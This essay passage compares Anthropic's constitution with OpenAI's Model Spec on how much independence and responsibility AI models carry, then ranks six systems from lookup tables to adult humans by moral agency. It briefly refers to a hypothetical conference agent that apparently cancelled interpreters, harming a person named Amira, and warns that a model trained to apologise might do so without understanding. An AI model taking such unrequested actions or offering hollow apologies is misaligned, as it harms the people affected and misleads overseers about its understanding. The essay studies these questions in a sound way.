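Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, sets out how the company wants them to think and behave. Anthropic hopes Claude will be a good and wise agent and will take ownership of its mistakes as a mature adult would. The company asks Claude to hold itself to a higher standard for what it does without instructions and for harm it causes directly. But Anthropic also describes itself as ultimately responsible for Claude and treats Claude's moral status as deeply uncertain.

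The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec give the company's models less independence. A model may pursue only the goals that its instructions and the Spec entail, and may not appoint itself an enforcer of law or morality. The Spec leaves open whether the models have any subjective experience.

Anthropic treats Claude a little as parents treat a child, asking it to take responsibility before anyone is sure that it can. OpenAI's rules are more like those for an employee with narrow duties. Both companies' documents describe what the developer wants from its models, so neither is evidence that the models pass the moral-reasons test. Training a model to admit mistakes may make that test harder to apply, since the conference agent might apologise to Amira whether or not it understood what it had done wrong.

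### The six systems

- The lookup program is a tool. If it plays a bad move, the person who made the table is at fault.
- The chess engine is a tool as well, even though its opponents do best to think about what it wants.
- The game character is a tool. Players who object to a guard that beats burglars after they surrender should complain to the studio.
- The AI agent built on a language model is best treated for now as a source of harm whose aims are worth investigating, and which people may correct or shut down. Its developer and the organisation using it should answer for what it does. Making it a legal person would help victims only if it came with money.
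- The corporation is a responsible agent and a legal person. Because a fine can fall on people who did nothing wrong, courts may also need to pursue the managers who made the decision.
- The adult human is a responsible agent and a legal person with full moral standing. If she had cancelled the interpreters, Amira could have demanded an explanation from her, but nobody would have had the right to rewrite her values.
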